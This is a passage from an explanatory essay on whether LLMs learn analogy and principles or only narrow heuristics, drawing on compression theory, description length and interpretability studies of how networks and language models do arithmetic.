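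Chollet illustrates the difference with two tasks, sorting numbers and recognising handwritten digits. A neural network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, but it needs a massive amount of training data and still makes occasional mistakes. To sort ten numbers, it needs retraining on even more data. A few lines of Python sort a list of any length correctly every time. The advantage reverses for handwritten digits. A programmer writing the rules by hand needs code that counts closed loops and locates each digit's centre of mass, and might reach 90% accuracy after thousands of lines. A network trained on examples does better with much less effort.

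The contrast is a good guide to which tool suits which job, but it isn't sharp. Chollet calls the two kinds a spectrum, since a continuous function with enough parameters can imitate a discrete program. Gentner and Markman (1997) go further in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, arguing that people judge ordinary similarity by the same process of aligning structures that they use for analogy. If they are right, a system that is good at judging similarity may already have part of what analogy requires.

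The sorting example also has little bearing on LLMs as people use them. An LLM can write the few lines of Python and, if it has the tools, run them. Its network may never sort reliably in a single pass, but the system as a whole still produces a general rule.

Chollet's harshest statement about LLMs, that they have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time", refers to models that only retrieve what training stored in them. In the same chapter he says that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model previewed in December 2024, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, although at enormous cost. So by his account, some of the missing half appeared once developers let a language model work on each problem for a long time.

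### The argument for necessity

Chollet's theory can be turned into an argument that every general intelligence needs these abilities:

1. A general intelligence will meet situations that differ from everything it has met before.
2. It can handle such a situation only through structure that the situation shares with what it already knows.
3. Therefore it must extract structure from experience and recombine it.

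**The future is novel.** Language alone makes this premise plausible. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, there would be 10³⁰ sensible sentences, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a typical pretraining run. No machine could store a separate response to each, so the giant table of answers that would satisfy Legg and Hutter's definition is physically impossible to build.

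How much novelty a machine must face, however, depends on the definition of AGI. Chollet's definition requires novelty, while OpenAI's charter requires only most economically valuable work, much of which is routine. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, describes in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* how far a large stock of ready-made methods might go. An LLM told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis thinks it slots the new name into an arithmetic template it already has, and that LLMs do everything this way, with templates as abstract as "do mathematical reasoning". He admits that if the number of truly different problem types is limited, this approach would lead to general intelligence in the limit, but he suspects it would be ruinously inefficient.

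**Intelligence can handle new situations only if they share structure with past ones.** Chollet points out that no intelligence could respond sensibly to a situation that had nothing in common with the past. A machine could find an answer by brute search without relying on past experience, but this could take far too long. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step programs, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Narrowing the search requires knowing which programs tend to be useful, and that knowledge is structure carried over from earlier problems.

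Trial and error is a better alternative. Chollet says that a neural network might need tens of thousands or millions of launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts. In a simulator, millions of launches may be practical. The network still relies on shared structure there, because it can learn only if later launches resemble earlier ones, but it doesn't need structure from other fields. The premise is therefore strongest where mistakes are expensive or time is short.

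The premise also leaves open what kind of structure is needed. Analogy by similarity is sometimes enough, as when a new beetle shares structure with a prototype. It fails when small differences matter. The sums 4,998 + 1 and 4,999 + 1 look almost identical, but every digit of the answer changes, from 4,999 to 5,000. A system that has to be right about arithmetic, computer code or contracts needs something that behaves like an exact rule. This is a good reason to think most useful forms of AGI would need more than similarity.

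**So a general system must extract structure and recombine it.** The premises don't quite support this conclusion, because evolution or a training process might extract the structure, leaving the finished system only to apply it. Chollet says insect brains work this way, because evolution encoded their behaviour in DNA. A system with a large memory might also store individual cases and compare them directly with each new one, as Hofstadter's refusal to separate memories from concepts suggests. It would then use analogies without forming principles.

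Recombination is harder to do without. If there are far more situations than a system could store, and they consist of familiar parts in new arrangements, the system must be able to combine those parts in ways it has never seen. Even Ruthenis's templates do this when they accept a new variable name and feed one result into another, so the dispute is about whether they can do it flexibly enough.

### Systematicity and neural networks

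Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous attack on neural networks on recombination in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that people's abilities come in related sets, so anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity, which is unrelated to Gentner's systematicity principle. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property because the same rule combines the same parts in either order. Nothing in a neural network's design prevents it from learning one sentence without the other.

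They anticipated the reply that a network could learn to combine symbols. They said the network would then merely be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs, much as transistors are the hardware for a word processor. This makes their view hard to refute by experiment, because a network's failure at systematic tasks would support their view of networks, and they could explain any success by saying that the network must contain symbols.

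Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the practical part of the claim in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They asked people to work out the meanings of made-up words from a few examples. One word might stand for a coloured circle, and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word's circle three times". Participants then had to combine "fep" for the first time with a colour word they had just learned. The 25 participants gave the right answer about 81% of the time.

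Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of similar puzzles, changing the meanings of the words each time. Memorising those meanings therefore didn't help, and the network could improve only by getting better at combining what it had just seen. It scored about 82% on the puzzles given to people and made some of the same kinds of mistakes they did. But it failed on other tests that required new sentence structures or longer outputs than it had seen in training.

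The experiment shows that a standard network can recombine parts systematically. The network learned to do so from training chosen to encourage it, so the result doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that nothing in the design guarantees the ability. That the ability can be learned matters more for AGI than the lack of a guarantee, because a developer can use any training that works. Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about the guarantee because they wanted to explain why every normal human mind is systematic.

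### The Bitter Lesson

People who favour scaling often answer arguments like these with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years, AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then simpler methods that made better use of growing computer power overtook those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the two methods that kept improving with more computation, and Sutton advised researchers to build in only the means of discovering knowledge.

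Chess turned out not to require the abilities that people seem to use to play it. Chollet recounts that in the 1970s Allen Newell proposed chess as a grand goal for AI, because playing it seemed to involve perception, reasoning, memory and study. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but researchers learned little about human intelligence from it.

Chollet and Sutton draw different but compatible conclusions from such cases. Chollet sees them as examples of how high skill at one task need not mean general ability. Sutton thinks researchers should stop trying to make machines work the way they believe people think. He objects to writing abstractions in by hand, but a system that learns them would fit his advice. His essay is therefore good evidence against hand-coding analogies, but hardly any evidence that machines can do without them. It is also not a straightforward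 endorsement of LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that LLMs imitate what people have written, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

A more direct objection to necessity is that very different mechanisms can perform the same function. Two sorting programs, for example, can use entirely different steps and always return the same list. Even if Gentner's theory is completely correct about how people interpret analogies, another system could reach the same conclusions from the same cases by steps unlike ours. Showing that every general intelligence must use structure-mapping would require ruling out all such alternatives, which neither Gentner's theory nor Chollet's does.

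### One core or many skills?

Some researchers think general intelligence can take only a narrow range of forms. Ruthenis argues that it is a single capacity, which a system either has or lacks. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In his view, a system that just misses the threshold differs in kind from one that crosses it. He also cites probability theory, which a few reasonable requirements establish as the correct way to reason under uncertainty.

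Ruthenis's argument for a core starts with the fact that the world is too large for any agent to model in full detail, so the agent must work with summaries. The rules change from one level of description to the next. A ball does not behave like the particles that make it up, and the rules of grammar don't explain how stories work. Since an agent can't know in advance what the next level will be like, Ruthenis concludes that it must be able to model anything, and that any generally capable agent would be general in exactly the sense that humans are.

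One reader commented on the essay that the comparison with Turing-completeness may support the opposite conclusion, because that threshold is so low that even some computers with a single instruction cross it. If intelligence is similar, AI may have passed the threshold long ago, and the remaining differences are of degree. The reader also noted that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all once seemed to need a general core, but engineers built systems that could do each without one.

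Ruthenis said that if there were no core, he would expect animals to show more varied kinds of thinking, and octopuses to carry out successful plans that we were fundamentally unable to understand. This is a prediction, but a weak one, because people could understand an octopus through a large collection of skills as well as through a single faculty. He also concedes that it is very hard to tell from the outside whether a system in the middle range, where he places LLMs, has the core.

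Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, also expects a fairly simple core. He thinks it is a learning algorithm, like the one in the human brain, that AI researchers have yet to discover. The size of the genome gives this some support, because the instructions for building a human learner must fit in less than 800 megabytes of DNA, only part of which concerns the brain. Those instructions could still be complicated by an engineer's standards. They also don't include what a person goes on to learn, so a simple learning algorithm might still fill a brain with thousands of separate skills.

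If there is such a core, an LLM might find it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning solves problems, and blind search has produced general intelligence at least once, through evolution. But human researchers have designed every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer. We also can't infer much from evolution's one success about whether blind search would work again on a budget a company could afford.

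In her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell observes that a person's ability at one kind of task often predicts their ability at similar ones, while AI systems can do well on some problems and fail on others much like them. This is compatible with the strong common factor Krakauer found among language models, because he compared average scores between models and she is describing unevenness within a single model. Such unevenness is easier to explain if current models have many partly separate skills. But it cannot show that a general intelligence has to be built differently, since a large enough collection of such skills might have no important gaps.

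### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that general intelligence needs analogy and principles is defensible only as a claim about function. A system that has to cope with open-ended novelty in a limited number of attempts must respond correctly to unfamiliar cases because of relations they share with familiar ones, and it must handle familiar parts in new combinations. This claim depends on how AGI is defined, and is weakest if the definition covers mostly routine work. The case for principles is weaker than the case for structural analogy, because a system with enough memory might reason from stored cases instead. With short rules, it would still need less memory and experience, which matters a great deal if AGI means efficient learning.

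Nobody has shown that a general intelligence must store explicit symbols, search through programs, contain a single core or match relations in the way Gentner describes. To argue that LLMs lack the analogy and principles that general intelligence requires, critics therefore cannot rely on the fact that a transformer works differently from a mind. They need to show that LLMs fail on problems with a familiar structure and unfamiliar contents, and that further training would not fix this.

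## Why might predicting text force a model to learn principles?

Many defenders of LLMs think that models can learn principles by being trained to predict text, without anyone having to build them in. They argue that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, and that beyond a certain point the only way to compress text further is to find the rules behind it. The link between prediction and compression is a theorem. The claim that further compression requires finding the rules holds for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, but people disagree about how much of it applies to the networks that companies train.

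### How a predictor shortens a file

Suppose that a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. A method called arithmetic coding lets them use the model's predictions to do so:

1. The sender takes the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a stretch as wide as its probability. After "The cat sat on the", with the same invented probabilities as before, "mat" gets 0 to 0.5, "sofa" gets 0.5 to 0.75, and all other tokens share the rest.
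2. The next word is "sofa", so the sender keeps only the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75.
3. The model now predicts what follows "sofa". If it gives a full stop a probability of 1/2, the full stop gets the first half of the remaining stretch, from 0.5 to 0.625.
4. When the text ends, the sender transmits enough binary digits to pick out the final stretch. Here the three bits 100 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.100 lies in it.
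5. The receiver runs the same model, divides the line in the same way and reads off the tokens.

The loss was 2 bits for "sofa" and 1 bit for the full stop, and the code is 3 bits long. The match isn't always exact, but it is always close:

code length ≤ total loss + 2 bits

Those 2 extra bits are the total for the whole text, however long it is, so lowering the loss and shortening the code are the same task. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that training a language model in the standard way trains it to compress.

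A compressor can also be used to predict. If adding "mat" to a file lengthens its compressed version by 1 bit and adding "sofa" lengthens it by 2, we can read these as probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to fill in the right half of photographs. Its completions were much noisier than those of a language model, though neither produced a coherent picture.

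Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain why turning a compressor into a predictor works less well. They prove that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within an average of 2 bits per text, to compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code does too. Arithmetic coding preserves order, but some compressors don't. The equivalence does not hold for compressors in general, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

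As a rough illustration, suppose a file gives the product of two enormous primes, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them to recover the product. A next-token predictor has to process the product first, so it would need to factor it to predict the primes, and nobody knows how to factor such a number quickly on an ordinary computer. A method that compresses well may therefore predict poorly. The argument about LLMs needs only the reverse step, from prediction to compression, which doesn't have this problem.

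### When a rule is worth its length

A short code for a text is not yet a principle. To connect the two, we have to count the bits needed for the rule as well as those needed for the data:

total description length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the model or rule M that makes L(M) + L(D | M) smallest. L(M) is the length of the rule's description, and L(D | M) is the length of the description of the data D for someone who already has the rule.

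If a text contains many sums of two random three-digit numbers, the numbers being added take the same space to store with or without a rule for addition. The rule only affects the storage needed for the answers. Each answer is between 200 and 1,998, and storing one of these 1,799 possibilities takes about 11 bits. With the rule, the answers can be calculated instead of stored. We will assume the rule takes 3,000 bits, an invented figure that would allow a program of 375 characters.

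| Different sums in the text | Memorising the answers | Storing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 273 | 3,003 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 110,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 810,000 (every possible sum) | 8,910,000 bits | 3,000 bits |

Below about 270 sums, memorising them takes less space than storing the rule for addition, so a learner that minimises description length should not learn the rule. Above that number, the rule is shorter by a margin that grows with the number of sums. The rule also gives the answers to sums that are not in the text, although the calculation only measured space.

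A rule is worth learning if it is useful enough times, even if those uses make up a tiny share of the text. Suppose another principle also takes 3,000 bits and saves 11 bits per use, but is useful only once in every ten billion tokens. In a trillion tokens it would come up 100 times and save 1,100 bits, too few to make it worth learning. In a typical pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens it would come up 2,000 times and save 22,000 bits, more than seven times the number it takes. Supporters of scaling therefore have a reason to expect that more data will bring new abilities as well as more facts.

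In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short rules into a general theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could predict the data and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2^(−n), much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the program assigned to the data so far, and uses the updated weights to average the programs' predictions. A table of 300 memorised sums is 300 bits longer than the addition rule, so its initial weight is 2³⁰⁰ times smaller. Delétang and colleagues explain that the method's total loss is guaranteed to exceed any given program's by at most that program's length. Even over a million sums, its loss would be at most 3,000 bits, the length of the addition rule, above that of a predictor that could add from the start. But no computer can run this procedure, just as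 none can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure.

Pretraining differs from this theory because its loss corresponds only to L(D | M) and doesn't count the length of the model. A large enough network could therefore, in principle, score perfectly by memorising all its training text. Real networks are too small to do this, because a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, a fiftieth of the 100 trillion bytes that LeCun estimates for public internet text.

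Memorising is also a poor strategy when new cases keep appearing in the text. In a single pass through the data, a model has to predict each passage before it has learned from it. A learner that only memorises needs 11 bits to encode every sum it hasn't seen, while one that has found the rule needs none. The losses from a single pass, plus the length of the training program, add up to the length of a complete code for the text. The receiver can run the same training program and rebuild the model while decoding, so the sender never has to transmit the model's parameters. This method, called prequential coding, extends the compression argument to very large networks.

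### Sutskever's detective story

In March 2023, Sutskever told NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that text is "a projection of the world", according to the transcript in Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). To compress text very well, he argued, a network must learn something about the process that produced it, including people's motives and situations. He gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever holds that as a model gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text increases.

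He offered two pieces of evidence. OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units had come to track whether a review was positive or negative. And language models trained only on text can identify red as more similar to orange than to blue. Both examples show that prediction can teach a network things nobody labelled, but neither involves a principle.

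In an interview with Patel the same month, Sutskever disputed the idea that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. He argued that if a model understands what makes ordinary people write as they do, it could work out what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. This claim goes beyond what the compression argument supports, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that exists, and this imaginary person has written none.

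The detective story also has a weakness, because solving the mystery barely lowers a model's total loss. Suppose there are eight suspects, so that a blind guess at the name has a loss of 3 bits. If the novel has 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits each, its total loss is 300,000 bits, and solving the mystery lowers that by one part in 100,000. A model could get some of this reduction by learning that the most obvious suspect is usually innocent, or all of it by having read a review that reveals the ending. Even a larger drop in loss wouldn't show that the model had solved the mystery, since it could come from better prediction of punctuation.

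Sutskever complained to Patel in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. This suggests that the losses achieved by then had not forced models to learn the rules that people learn. It doesn't refute his earlier argument, since he could say that models still don't predict well enough.

### What language models compress

Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. According to their abstract, it compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The detailed results in the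 same version of the paper give worse figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, which still beat both formats.

| Compressed size as a share of the original | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| The same, with its own size counted | 17.7% | 216.5% | 228.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
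| The same, with its own size counted | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

Delétang and colleagues had trained the small transformer only on Wikipedia, and its training data included a tenth of the test text. It compressed that text better than gzip, even counting the model's own size, but it more than doubled the size of the images and recordings. What Chinchilla had learned was useful for those other kinds of data too. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns in each short piece of data as it read. These patterns could be quite simple, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to find regularities in unfamiliar data, but not that it understands photographs or speech.

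The last row repeats the addition example with larger numbers. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is far too much to send along with one gigabyte of text. It saves about 0.24 gigabytes more than gzip on each gigabyte of Wikipedia, so if that saving held, it would offset its own size after about 580 gigabytes. Pretraining datasets are many times larger than that, so the model's size doesn't undermine the argument when data are plentiful. But a "rule" of 140 gigabytes also has room for an enormous number of memorised facts and heuristics alongside any principles.

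In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress better also do better on benchmarks. They measured how many bits 31 public models needed per character of recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, negative because better models need fewer bits. Differences in compression therefore account for about 86% of the variation in overall scores (0.93 squared). The models came from many organisations and differed in design, so the pattern is not limited to one product line.

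The compression argument predicts this result, but so do rival explanations. Larger models with more training data both compress text better and score higher, and the same correlation would appear if they improved by storing more facts and heuristics. The correlation was considerably weaker when the text didn't suit the benchmark, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of code with scores for general knowledge. It can also fail when a model's training data includes benchmark questions. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They showed signs of this exposure, so Huang and colleagues excluded them from that part of the analysis.

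The study covers only base models, which have only been pretrained. Huang and colleagues explain that further training makes a model a worse general-purpose compressor, because it then models questions and answers instead of arbitrary text. Their result therefore doesn't extend directly to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may improve a model's problem-solving while making it worse at predicting what people would have written.

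### The shortest rule and the rule a network finds

Even when a principle gives the shortest description of the data, training may not find it. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. In the addition example, a network might learn to estimate each answer roughly, narrowing it to ten consecutive numbers. It might also memorise the final digit for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Exactly one of the ten candidates has the right final digit, so the two heuristics together give the correct answer every time. The loss on three-digit sums would then be zero, so training would not push the network to learn to carry digits. The same network could fail completely on twenty-digit sums.

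Another obstacle for rare principles is that their effect on the average loss is far too small to notice. The principle that comes up once in ten billion tokens saves 22,000 bits over a full training run of 20 trillion tokens. That is far more than the number of bits needed to describe it, but only about a billionth of a bit per token.

The average understates how much these cases affect training, because a model that gets one badly wrong receives a strong correction. But billions of other tokens alter the same parameters before the next case arrives, and the model can also fix each error by memorising a single answer. Developers can help by adding more examples of a rare skill to the training data, but they first have to know the skill is missing, which is harder for a principle nobody has thought to test.

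Limited computing power can also prevent a learner from finding the short rule behind its data. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small secret number into a long sequence. If the generator is good, no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the sequence from random noise without the secret number. A realistic learner therefore could not predict the sequence better than by guessing, even though the sequence has a very short description.

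In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that the information in data depends on how much computation the observer can do. They look for the model that minimizes the same total description length as before, L(M) + L(D | M), but with a limit on computing time. The length of that model, L(M), is the data's epiplexity, the structure that such an observer can learn. The bits still needed to describe the data, L(D | M), are its time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that observer. A file of random passwords has a lot of time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, while the workings of an algorithm have much more epiplexity.

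A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and add up the gap between its loss at each step and its final loss. If a network's loss was 11 bits on each of the first 273 sums, then fell to zero once it learned the rule, the total would be about 3,000 bits, the length of the rule.

Limited computation can also lead a model to learn more structure than the source of the data contained. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule determines which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything by running the rule. An observer with less power would do better to learn which shapes emerge, such as gliders that travel across the grid, and what happens when they meet. Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict such data can end up more complex than the program that generated it. The model would be like a biologist,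 who studies cells and organs because nobody can calculate an animal's behaviour from its atoms. If so, we should expect prediction to produce many useful intermediate-level principles, but sometimes to miss the short rule that generated the data.

Another difference between theory and practice is that the order of the data affects what a network learns but makes no difference in the theory of shortest descriptions. In a 2023 talk in Berkeley, Sutskever used compression to explain how networks learn from unlabelled data, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported. According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at the talk raised the order of the data as a weak point in the comparison.

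Finzi and colleagues note that LLMs learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They also report that some ways of ordering the same data gave networks more structural information (epiplexity), and better performance on unfamiliar tasks, despite a worse training loss. This suggests that lower loss is not a direct measure of understanding. Epiplexity isn't one either, since they caution that a model may absorb a lot of structure that is no use for a particular task.

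### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Writing Brahe's records in shorthand could also have shortened them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask why only Kepler's version improved anyone's understanding of the planets.

They answer that the two compressions use different kinds of structure. Kepler's laws capture regularities in how planets move, so he could use a few observations of Venus to predict its position on later days. Shorthand relies on regularities in the notation, so it might shorten other texts written the same way, but it wouldn't help him predict where Venus will be.

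Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that "comprehension is compression". In their view, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related that is good enough to predict what will happen. People don't have to store what they can predict, so understanding produces compression as a by-product, which they call its "representational shadow". Even a program that makes zip files finds real patterns, but only in which symbols and strings tend to recur.

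An LLM may have learned which words tend to occur together, the grammar of English, or how the things described in the text behave. We can't tell from the loss alone which of these structures it has captured. Queloz and Beckmann add that linguistic structure is not necessarily shallow, since a model of English grammar captures something much deeper than common word sequences.

Part of their account supports Sutskever's view. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, but they can't shorten a record of tides or falling objects. Newton's laws cover all three, so they give a shorter total description once the data include them all. A training set as broad as the internet should therefore favour deeper principles over narrow ones, at least for a learner that can find them.

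The most compact set of principles isn't always the most useful. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other standard connectives using a single one, "not both", written ↑. But using only this connective makes statements longer. "A or B", for example, becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). The ordinary connectives are better for everyday reasoning, although discovering that one is enough taught logicians something about logic.

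Queloz and Beckmann also want to explain why human understanding so often takes the form of a few short principles. They describe four pressures on it. The first is that a mental model has to predict well, and the second is that it has to be small enough to remember and simple enough to use in thought. These favour small, simple models, but they don't explain why people aim for something as compact as Kepler's three laws.

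The other two pressures are social. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, often without having seen much of the person's work. Asking for an explanation helps them judge, because someone who can state the principles behind a diagnosis or a repair can demonstrate competence in a short conversation. A good teacher can also pass those principles on in a lesson. On this account, human principles are short partly because people have to explain them and teach them to one another.

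They express the trade-off as a quantity that a learner tries to make as small as possible:

L(future data | M) + λ·L(M)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accurate prediction. A physicist looking for a universal law might set it high, while an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture might set it low. Learners have only past data to learn from, and may mistake chance patterns in it for rules. Favoring simplicity offers some protection against this.

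A system that only has to predict is under much less pressure to keep its model simple. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows accurate predictions but is too complicated to explain or teach. They place today's neural networks in this category, along with large climate models. If they are right, a network could understand a subject in their sense without containing anything we would recognise as a principle. A critic who looked inside it for laws like Kepler's might then be looking for the wrong thing.

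This is a philosophical hypothesis about human understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann offer no experiment that separates the social pressures from other causes. Kepler's laws, for example, are short at least partly because planetary orbits are simple. Skilled craftspeople and wise judges also often can't state the principles they rely on. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the social pressures are weaker in such cases or that the subject is hard to reduce to short principles. This may well be true, but if either reply is allowed, few examples could count against the hypothesis.

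Some of the same social pressures also affect LLMs. People wrote much of the training text to explain or teach, so it already contains many concise statements of principles. Developers then reward answers that human graders find clear. An LLM can therefore learn to state Kepler's laws by predicting textbook sentences, yet use something quite different to predict a planet's position. Researchers have tested whether networks trained on orbits learn such laws or some other structure.

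## Do trained models contain principles or many narrow rules?

A simpler case makes the orbit experiments easier to follow. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out exactly what they had learned. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The clock in their experiments had 113 hours, according to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

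### Adding by rotation

If the hours run from 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network saw some of them in training, and the researchers held back the rest as a test. At first it memorised the sums it saw. By the end of training it was using a method that also works for the others, which is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. The method relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

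cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network converts a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. It combines these as in the identities, which gives the cosine and sine of the total angle, w(a + b).
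3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for two invented frequencies, 1 and 40.

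| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| Wrong by 17 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.579 |

The real networks used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting particular frequencies from the network and measuring the effect on its answers.

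Nanda and colleagues also explained a puzzle called grokking. A network can answer all its training sums correctly but fail the held-back ones, then suddenly get those right after many more training steps. They found that the underlying change was gradual. The network first memorised the answers, then slowly built up the rotation method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Test scores jumped only in the last phase because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* explains, the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method. The training also penalised large parameters, which favours a compact method over thousands of stored answers.

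Gradient descent can lead a network to learn a principle, though its test score may not show this for a long time. Theorists are now working out why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, where random differences at the start of training give some features an advantage.

This example is favourable, though, because the network had a single task with an exact answer. It also cannot represent a number outside its clock. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five. Other training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums.

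### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and the methods found inside them are less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the parts of language models that do simple sums. They found a small set of neurons (the network's basic units) that each react to a narrow pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron, which they classified as serving results between 4 and 6, raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" the most. No single neuron works out the sum, but their combined effects usually give the right answer the highest score, and they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

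Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. These pathways closely resemble the pair of heuristics in the earlier three-digit example, which drove the loss to zero without any carrying. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, an explanation that came from what people write about addition and did not match its calculation.

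But the method may be more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. Children also memorise the hundred sums of two single digits, and we still say they can add. The last-digit component was also active in text that wasn't explicitly a sum, for example when Claude had to work out the year of a journal volume from its number. A component that works in such unrelated contexts has some of the generality of a principle. Unlike carrying, though, the traced method doesn't extend to numbers of arbitrary length. The tracing is also incomplete, as Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

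Akarsh Kumar and three colleagues argued in 2025 that a network can produce correct output even when its internal representation is disorganized. They compared two sets of small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred the first set by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. The researchers trained the second set with gradient descent to copy those pictures. In the bred skull network, changing one parameter could open the mouth without altering the rest of the face. In the trained copies, similar changes tended to distort the whole image. They call the trained networks' representations "fractured" because they store one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because they mix that regularity with others.

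They suggest that large models may have the same defect. But a network that reproduces one picture doesn't have to generalise, so it doesn't need a well-organised internal structure. The clock network developed a general method only because memorising didn't satisfy the whole training objective. The picture experiment is therefore good evidence that output alone doesn't reveal a network's structure, but much weaker evidence about LLMs.

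### A board that nobody showed the model

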